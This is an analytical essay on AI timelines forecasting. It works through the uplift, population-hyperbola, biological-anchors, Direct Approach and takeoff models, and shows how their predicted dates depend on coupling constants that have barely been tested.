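# Simple models of AI timelines and their dependence on untested coupling constants

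## What a simple timelines model is, with a worked example

An AI timelines model uses assumptions about the pace of AI progress to calculate a date, or a spread of dates, for some milestone, such as an AI that can do a software engineer's job or one that can carry out AI research without human help. Several of the best-known models have only a few parameters, which are numbers the modeller must supply. Some of these numbers come from data, some from other people's estimates, and many from judgement.

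A growth rate is the pace at which some quantity rises, for example doubling every five months. A milestone threshold is the value of that quantity at which the modeller counts the milestone as reached. Today's value, the growth rate and the threshold are enough to calculate a date. If one quantity in the model drives another, the model also needs a coupling constant, a number for how strong that effect is. For example, if better AI makes researchers faster and faster researchers make better AI, a coupling constant specifies how much faster the researchers become.

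### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model of about the smallest useful size. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted a date for the Automated Coder, their name for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the engineers at such a company: 2x means twice as fast. Since an uplift of 1x means no help at all, they extrapolate the uplift minus one, which is the gain from using AI, and they assume that this gain doubles at a steady pace. The wait is then

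waiting time = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is coding uplift today, d is the doubling time of the gain, and U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder has arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates (a median is a value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of) are u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

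Changing one input at a time and leaving the other two alone gives the following.

| Input changed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| none (u = 2, d = 5 months, U = 20) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| u = 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| u = 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| u = 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| d = 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| U = 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time d, and each month added to d adds more than four months to the wait. The other two inputs enter through a logarithm, so doubling the gain required at the milestone adds only one doubling time to the wait, as does halving the gain that engineers get today. But uplift estimates near 1x differ by many halvings of that gain. Lowering the estimate from 1.2x to 1.04x delays the date by almost a year. At exactly 1x, the gain is zero and the formula gives no date.

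In this small model, u only marks the starting point. It is also the closest thing the model has to a coupling constant, because it measures how strongly today's AI affects coding speed, and larger models use it as one.

Forecasters are seldom sure of the exact value of each parameter, so most of them run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from the range the forecaster finds plausible, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be u = 3, d = 4 months and U = 15, which gives 11 months. Another might be u = 1.2, d = 7 months and U = 30, which gives 50 months. Half the draws fall before the median date and half after. A 90% interval leaves out the earliest 5% and the latest 5%. The simulation shows how uncertainty about the parameters affects the date, but it adds no evidence, and if the ranges are too narrow, the interval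 will also be too narrow.

The final forecasts that Lifland and colleagues drew from their larger AI Futures Model, and then adjusted by hand, show how much room this leaves for judgement. Kokotajlo gives the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities are June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Both forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

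### Where present-day uplift comes from

The low values of u come from a trial by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks in advance, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers took 4% less, which gives u values of 1.2x and 1.04x. Both results are consistent with no effect. For the returning group, the 95% interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from about 1.6x down to 0.92x. The formula breaks down in the lower part of that range.

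METR argues convincingly that these figures understate the true speedup. The developers who liked AI most declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The trial also ended before the models of 2026 came out, and it did not include engineers at AI companies, whose uplift the formula requires.

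The high value comes from those engineers' own estimates. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a Slack poll in which 130 technical staff compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without any AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so a few huge answers count for less.) METR had faulted an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing.

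A more basic problem with asking people is that their estimates of AI speedup can be wrong or can overstate the value added. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. In a later survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent said their present tasks would take 3x longer without AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. The gap probably arises because people fill their time with tasks that AI has made quick but that add little value, such as building a dashboard nobody would have built by hand.

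Redwood Research's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a related doubt about the 4x. If it meant that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings, the author would cut his median wait for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. He thinks a speedup that large is very unlikely. His low-confidence guesses were 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. Using 1.75x instead of Kokotajlo's 2x delays the projected date by only two months.

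Some researchers have tried to estimate uplift from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, asked what this implies if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time sensibly. His estimate of the uplift to research output as a whole is stable at about 2.8x, which he lowers to 2.5x because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. His estimate for coding alone varies with how easily extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. If it substitutes well, engineers have moved most of their hours into coding, and a speedup of 4.2x per hour explains the eightfold output. If it substitutes poorly, they have moved hours out of coding, and the speedup must be about 23x. In the three-parameter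 model, 4.2x gives a wait of 13 months, while 23x means that we have already passed the threshold.

I doubt anyone at the AI Futures Project would accept that second reading. Kwa's arithmetic also depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before, but AI may simply write longer programs.

 Verbosity alone could bring the eightfold figure down to about 4.4x on his rough central estimate.

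The newest evidence, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. The pilot cannot be used to estimate u because nobody worked without AI, but it does bear on how the speedup grows from one model to the next. If the speedups multiply and Opus 4.6 gave 1.5x over working without AI on this task, Fable 5 gave 2.7x, and the gain more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.7.

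### The doubling time and the threshold

The doubling time rests on less evidence than present-day uplift, and the date is more sensitive to it. According to the AI Futures Project, the estimate starts from two staff surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, the median answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x, among people picked from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool. Seven months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. The gain over 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. However, Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth is slower.

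The two survey points are a median from selected heavy users and a geometric mean from a broader group, so part of the rise may come from the change of statistic. Between those two surveys, in November 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among power users, as quoted in a forum post by wunan. The gain doubled about every three months if measured from that median to the 4x of April 2026, but took at least seven months to double if measured from the mean. With the other inputs unchanged, the first doubling time implies that the Automated Coder is about a year away, and the second implies more than two and a half years.

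Kokotajlo's defence is that staff probably exaggerate, but that this does no harm unless the exaggeration has been growing. That holds if people inflate the gain by a constant factor. Cutting both gains to a third, for example, turns 4x into 2x but leaves the doubling time unchanged. It fails for other kinds of error. If everyone's answer is 0.2 too high, the true gain went from 0.05 to 2.8, and the doubling time drops from two months to five weeks. If everyone reports twice the true uplift, the first survey point becomes a slowdown and the doubling time can't be computed.

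Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers described slower growth. They put the value of their work with AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. They expected 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about twenty months. Putting these doubling times into the formula gives January 2029 and late 2033. Most respondents do not work at a leading AI company, and they were rating value across all their work, so neither doubling time can replace Kokotajlo's 5 months. Still, the gap between the two dates is a fair indication of how little these data narrow the forecast.

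The 20x threshold is also a judgement. The full model implies 32x in the median case, but the authors lowered it because an AI can complete coding tasks even if it is less efficient than a human. One reader objected under the post that no multiple of human speed shows that an AI could manage without humans. The objection seems right about the definition, but it changes the date only modestly as long as some finite threshold exists, since even 100x would add only a year.

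### Adding feedback

The three-parameter model has no feedback from AI to research. Its doubling time stays at 5 months whether engineers work twice as fast or twenty times as fast, even though those engineers are building the next AI. Lifland and colleagues chose steady growth as a reasonable default and let the doubling time shrink in their full model.

To include feedback, a modeller needs to know how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, and how much AI progress speeds up when research does. Neither speedup is one-for-one. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that coding productivity rose more than software output. For AI agents, this was because code review became a bottleneck. Computing power also limits AI research, since promising ideas need large experiments.

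A Redwood Research essay gives a rough formula for the second link. Research speed is labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45, and research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs supplying the rest. With these numbers, the pace of AI progress doubles when labour is about 5.3 times faster. The essay estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of around 8 times, while Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40 times. The essay also describes labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would change the 5.3 to about 21 and 3.7 respectively.

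This effect can be added to the three-parameter model by letting the doubling time shrink as progress speeds up from its present pace. If coding uplift counts as a speedup of all research labour, which is a generous assumption, the forecast falls from 21 months to 14 with an exponent of 0.55, 17 with 0.3, and 12 or 13 with 0.7. Diminishing returns to research would lengthen the forecast, and including them would require another constant.

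We cannot tell from older data which of these exponents is right. When AI gave researchers no help, labour speed was 1, and 1 to any power is 1. At an uplift of 1.04x, exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 imply research that is 1.2% or 2.8% faster, a difference that would be too small to detect amid the noise in any benchmark trend. At 20x, they imply research that is 2.5 or 8 times as fast. A model can therefore fit the whole record up to 2024 equally well with either exponent, but the dates it predicts after 2024 will differ.

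That is beginning to change now that AI does a noticeable part of the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and most of the exponents above are consistent with that range. For any model with feedback, it therefore matters which constants change the predicted date and whether anyone has tested them.

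## The 1960 population model that gave 13 November 2026

One model with feedback has been testable for more than sixty years. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation in which a larger population grows faster, and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. They chose the day as a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from the fit.

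### The fitted curve

Population biologists of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate. A species that can form coalitions plays as a single player against nature, and more members may make the coalition stronger. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population. They collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that brought the curve closest to them:

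N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The paper gives an error of 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates is about 7%. With an exponent of exactly 1, the curve would be a hyperbola, and the population would double each time the years remaining halved.

The 1960 paper also includes a kind of backtest. According to it, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against the date from the 1960 fit. They show that the estimate was converging, which is a weaker result than showing that an early fit predicts later populations correctly.

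### From a growth law to a date

The date follows from the growth law in a few steps. Suppose that a quantity N grows according to

dN/dt = cN^(1+ε)

with c and ε constant and ε above 0. The growth rate, meaning the yearly growth as a fraction of N, is then g = cN^ε. Here ε is the coupling constant: whenever N doubles, the growth rate is 2^ε times as high. Now take N^(−ε), which shrinks to zero as N goes to infinity. Its rate of change is

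d(N^(−ε))/dt = −εN^(−ε−1) × cN^(1+ε) = −εc

which does not depend on N. So N^(−ε) falls in a straight line, losing εc every year, and reaches zero after

T = N^(−ε) / (εc) = 1/(εg)

where N and g are the population and growth rate at the start. The exponent in the 1960 formula is 1/ε, which makes ε about 1.01. The fitted curve has a growth rate of 1.44% at the start of 1958, and 1/(1.01 × 0.0144) is 69 years.

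Infinity in a finite time sounds paradoxical, but it only requires the doublings to speed up enough. With ε = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. From 1958 the first would take about 34 years, the next 17, then 8.5, and the endless series adds up to 69. (The paper puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

Keeping the growth rate of 1958 and changing only ε gives the following.

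| ε | Growth rate after N doubles | Wait from 1958 | Year N becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as high | 35 years | 1992 |
| 1.01 | 2.01 times | 69 years | 2026 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 139 years | 2097 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 278 years | 2236 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 696 years | 2653 |
| 0.01 | 1.007 times | about 7,000 years | about 8900 |
| 0 | unchanged | no date | never |

At ε = 0, N grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, and is finite at every date. Just above 0, very small differences in ε move the date of infinite N by centuries, although nobody could tell an ε of 0.01 from 0 in a population record.

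This also affects any forecast that treats ε as uncertain. Suppose the growth rate is 2% and ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The wait is 50/ε years, so its median is 100 years, but it has a 10% chance of exceeding 500 years and a 1% chance of exceeding 5,000, and its mean is infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to AI software in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. For a version with random progress, they prove that the mean wait is also infinite if values of ε just above 0 are plausible at all, even though the explosion is certain for every positive ε.

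The time to reach a finite threshold is much less sensitive to ε. At the 1958 growth rate, a thousandfold increase in N takes 481 years with ε = 0, 464 with ε = 0.01 and 347 with ε = 0.1. Much stronger coupling still shortens it greatly, to just under 69 years with ε = 1.01.

### How the formula did after 1960

The model did well for a few decades. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), a short item on a curiosities website, reports that population stayed on track through 1973. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Fowler's *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) treats it as established that the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, the case ε = 1. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really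 Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that the data no longer supported the model once he extended them to 2010.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The 1960 formula requires growth of 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% by late 1979 and more in every year after that. Actual growth never went above 2.1%, so the growth law had failed by 1979 at the latest. Population stayed ahead of the curve for another fifteen years because it had built up a lead while growth was faster than the formula required, so checking population alone would reveal the failure decades late.

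The formula T = 1/(εg) shows the change sooner. With ε = 1.01, the 1968 growth rate gives 2015, eleven years before the original date, and the 2020 growth rate gives about 2115.

The population itself eventually fell below the formula's values too. In 1997 it was 5.92 billion, about 6% below the formula's 6.3 billion, which was still within the scatter of the original fit. For mid-2023 the formula gives 54 billion, while the World Bank's figure is 8.06 billion. The formula also gives growth of 29% a year at that point, more than would be possible if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year and nobody died.

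The United Nations' 2022 projections show 9.7 billion people in 2050 and a peak of around 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Reaching 9.7 billion from the 2023 figure requires average growth of only about 0.7% a year. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, expects a much earlier peak, at 8.23 billion in 2030. But his equation puts the peak at the date when the old hyperbola would have reached infinity, so the 2030 date depends heavily on the type of curve he chose.

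### Which coupling failed

In the loop behind the 1960 equation, more people produce more inventions, and better technology then allows the population to grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues represented both effects with a single exponent, ε. For most of history, Roodman explains, a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep ultimately meant more people, while living standards hardly improved. In the last century or so this reversed as people became richer and had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth.

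Economists call this change the demographic transition. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the transition, combined with a theory in which the economy produces its own technology, can explain both the acceleration of growth over the last 10,000 years and the steady growth in income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. Alexander (2019) describes the slowdown in *1960* as a cancelled singularity, because fewer additional people meant fewer additional researchers. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

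The 1960 paper was right about the food supply, the part of the loop that most worried its critics. It predicted that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death instead of starving. It also noted that stopping growth would require families of just over two children, which meant cutting the birth rate by about half. It described a mechanism for this as extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. It did not consider that growing richer might itself lead people to have fewer children.

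A close fit to past data could not show whether the growth law would change, because estimates of world population contain almost no information about this link. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and population totals don't show whether growth came from more births or fewer deaths. Birth rates had already fallen in richer countries well before 1960. The paper used only world totals, partly to remove the effects of migration, but this also removed the differences between countries that could have shown how family size changes as incomes rise. The small error on the exponent measures how tightly the estimates cluster around the curve and does not include the chance that the growth law will change.

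Modern data suggest that the growth pattern had changed before. According to Yakovenko, the fast hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Population before 1700 follows a slower curve that would reach infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase in people became about four times as large, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, an estimate by Elizabeth I would have missed 2026 by more than a thousand years, rather than coming within 110. The difference arises partly because he uses later reconstructions of early population, which are themselves rough.

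Even within the period of fast growth, the data do little to determine the date of the singularity. Yakovenko reports an earlier analysis by Johansen and Sornette, which used population up to 2000 and tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, and each gave a decent fit. A higher exponent can therefore offset a later date.

The 1960 result can be read more favourably as a limit on how long the growth pattern could last. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the conditions behind the result: no large-scale disaster, a cooperative world society, an unlimited food supply and a growth rate that kept rising as before. Since an infinite population is impossible, the calculation shows that at least one of these conditions had to fail before 2026. That was correct and useful to know in 1960. But the growth rate started falling 58 years before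 that date, and nothing in the fit indicated when this would happen or which condition would fail.

### Roodman's version with randomness

David Roodman, of the funder then called Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on this approach by studying economic output instead of population. He considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate, and its growth has slowed less. His data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He kept the idea that growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, and added random shocks so that simulated histories can include plagues and booms. He ran 10,000 simulated paths, each time drawing new values for the model's four parameters from the range the data allow.

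The paths fit the data very well, with actual output mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. The probability that a path never explodes is 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but he reports that it remained almost certain.

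The simulated paths reflect random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters, but Roodman points out that they leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. The error of 5.5 years given in 1960 left this out too. The equation could be wrong about future output or population in a way that varying its parameters would not reveal.

Roodman also backtested the model by fitting it to data up to one date and simulating the path to the next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. He takes this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the simulated range, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies. These errors are more informative than the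 overall fit because they show that the model failed to predict both the largest acceleration in the record and the current slowdown.

Roodman reads the infinity in 2047 as the point where something the model leaves out starts to matter, not as a prediction that output will become infinite. For example, innovations take time to spread, and Li and colleagues prove that in one version of the growth equation, any fixed delay in the feedback prevents the model from reaching infinity in finite time. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable and that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI, but he says the slowdown could be permanent.

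The median was still 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), which compared the result with a more conventional forecast. In that forecast, growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows or stops and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. At a steady 2.5%, the world economy in 2047 would be twice as large as in 2019.

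## Models that tie AI milestones to training compute

Roodman's model has no input for how developers build AI. Between 2020 and 2025, several forecasters instead estimated how many calculations it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, and then when a developer could afford that many. They counted calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

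### Biological anchors

The best known of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The report began when Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Half of Cotra's model is a probability distribution over the FLOP it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. She based it on comparisons with biology, called anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists six of them. One is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, and another is the computation one human brain does between birth and age 32. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other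 three assume a network that uses about as much processing power as a brain, and differ in the horizon, which is how long the AI must work before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra took a weighted average of the six and gave a 10% probability to all of them being too low.

The other half of the model projects how much training a developer can afford each year. It multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and by the efficiency of the algorithms to get effective compute.

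| Input | Basis in 2020 | Assumption | Outcome by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | judgement, guided by biology | wide distribution | still unknown |
| Hardware prices | measured trend | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | close |
| Spending on the largest run | trend, building plans and judgement | fast growth to about $200 billion, then 3% a year | close |
| Length of training runs | left out | no change | runs got longer |
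| Algorithmic efficiency | one paper, adjusted by judgement | doubles every 2.5 years | far too slow |

The median date was about 2050. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) lists the dates that Cotra's projections give for fixed training requirements: 2043 for 10^33 FLOP, 2050 for 10^36 and 2062 for 10^39. A thousandfold increase adds more years at the upper end because spending growth has slowed by then. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so an AI that needs feedback over a month instead of ten seconds needs about 10^5 times as much compute. On these figures, the choice of horizon alone moves the date by more than a decade.

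The strangest anchors had the least effect on the forecast. The evolution anchor counts only neurons and omits the environments in which animals evolved, so it could be too low by many orders of magnitude. But it is already at the late end of the distribution, so raising it hardly changes the median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and a version with only the most plausible anchor gives almost the same date. One of the report's broader conclusions also depends on few of its assumptions. The blog Cold Takes pointed out that if AI models kept growing at the estimated rates, even the compute required by the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

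### The input that was wrong

Cotra warned readers about the weakest input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed a slower doubling of efficiency every 2.5 years, or 1.3x a year, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has trained yet.

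Astral Codex Ten uses later measurements by Epoch AI to put the actual gain at 3.0x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 30% of the shortfall came from Cotra's adjustment and the rest from the paper she started with. Image classification was a poor guide because gains are much slower on a task where researchers have already found the easy improvements.

Her assumptions together implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, while the measured figure is 10.7x. A rough calculation shows how much each side contributed to the error in the date. It assumes that transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, which the retrospective treats as a typical distance, and that growth never slows.

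| Rates used | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Wait from 2020 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8x | 1.3x | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| measured compute only | 3.6x | 1.3x | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| measured algorithms only | 2.8x | 3.0x | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| both measured | 3.6x | 3.0x | 11.7 years | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes most of the difference. By comparison, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than two years at Cotra's rates and by about one year at the measured rates.

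Cotra had provided tools for changing the inputs, so any reader could have found this. But her headline distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, now of Apollo Research, identified a reason in a critique that the retrospective quotes. The model used single numbers for the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, but a wide distribution for the compute requirement, which probably made the range of dates too narrow. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also warned that the elaborate model might depend on just one or two parameters, although he was mainly worried about hardware prices. Errors like this are one reason RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want independent institutions to stress-test influential models.

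The retrospective still counts the report as a success in most respects, which seems fair. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more effective compute, as the model assumed, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. It is still unclear whether the training requirement was right.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) replaces the biological comparisons with a measured property of language models, their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Scaling laws describe loss as a fixed floor, due to the unpredictability of language, plus an excess that shrinks as developers add compute.

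Epoch connected this to human ability through an imitation game. A judge reads scientific text and decides whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a whole paper to be 90% sure, Epoch counts the AI as at least as good as a scientist at writing papers, and assumes that such an AI could automate science. The excess loss is also the average evidence per token available to a perfect judge, so halving it doubles the text the judge needs.

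Human judges are slower than perfect ones, which introduces two constants that nobody had measured. The first, the slowdown factor, is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. The second is how much text the AI must produce without being detected. Epoch put the slowdown factor between 6.6 and 433 (10th to 90th percentile) and described an experiment that could measure it. Combining these estimates with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a median date of 2033 for transformative AI.

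Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how far the date moves in Epoch's interactive version.

| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| none | 2033 |
| slowdown factor between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| AI must go undetected for ten times as much text | 2057 |

The effects are so large because of the scaling law, which Epoch took from a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. With DeepMind's published exponents and the best split between model size and data, the excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Going undetected for twice as much text therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, and ten times as much text takes about 3 million times as much. Dividing the slowdown factor by ten has the same effect, so a modest disagreement about how well people judge text leads to compute estimates that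 differ by many orders of magnitude.

Changes in the other direction moved the date much less, and Convergence Analysis never got a median earlier than 2025. The interactive version excludes any requirement that past training runs had already met, so optimistic values can bring the date forward only slightly.

In 2024, Epoch's researchers also found that DeepMind's fitted law didn't match DeepMind's own data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into Epoch's published code, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Even before the correction, the published code gave a later median date than the interactive version, probably because it uses different values for the two judgement constants. If so, those constants account for up to 21 years of difference, about twice the effect of correcting the fitted law.

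The median of 2033 looks better today than Cotra's 2050, partly because Epoch started from a much faster rate of algorithmic progress, about 2.5x a year in computer vision. The game has aged less well because it relies on loss, which describes a language model after its first stage of training, on raw text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Gains from that stage make the date earlier than the scaling law alone implies. This fits Epoch's description of its requirement as an upper bound, but it also means that we can't use the law to estimate how far below the bound the true requirement lies.

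### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI does nothing to speed up its own development. Tom Davidson kept her distribution over training requirements, added a feedback loop, and brought the median down from 2053 to 2043. (His milestone is AI that could do essentially all cognitive work, a higher bar than Cotra's, which is why her date appears here as 2053.)

He divides cognitive work into tasks and weights each by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if using AI for it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year. His main new parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can readily do 20% of these tasks and one that can do all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

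The evidence for that number is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and he "heroically" extrapolates from this to a gap of about two orders of magnitude. The range of difficulty across language-model benchmarks suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The gap would be larger still if 20% of tasks need only a few seconds of coherent work while the rest require training over months.

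Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A more detailed simulation, still without AI's help, gives about twelve. Feedback cuts this to about five. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up by at least 1/(1 − x). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise this to at most

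1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number describing how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The closer ρ is to zero, the less the remaining human tasks hold everything else back. Davidson's guess is −0.5, so automating half the tasks speeds up research by between 2x and 8x. The upper figure would be 4x with ρ at −1 and 32x with ρ at −0.25. At 5% automation, however, the three values allow at most 1.11x, 1.17x and 1.29x, so early data could hardly tell them apart, as with the exponents for labour speed.

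Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs. The median time from 20% to full automation was three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from about ten months to more than twelve years. He then moved each parameter from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap, the loss from having more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

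The compute requirement also has the largest effect on the arrival date. Lowering its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moved full automation from 2043 to 2034. Letting an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer brought the date forward by about five years. For software, Davidson used Cotra's slow doubling time of 2.5 years, and he estimated that a shorter one would bring the date forward by two to five years.

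If the final requirement stays fixed, a wider gap lengthens the transition but brings full automation earlier, because AI reaches 20% sooner and helps with research for longer. Some of this behaviour comes from how the code assigns requirements to partial automation. Raising the final requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 while leaving the 20% level unchanged lowers the 5% requirement by a factor of about twelve, though there is no obvious reason why harder final tasks should make the first ones easier. Investors, who Davidson assumes take notice at 6%, then do so about two and a half years earlier.

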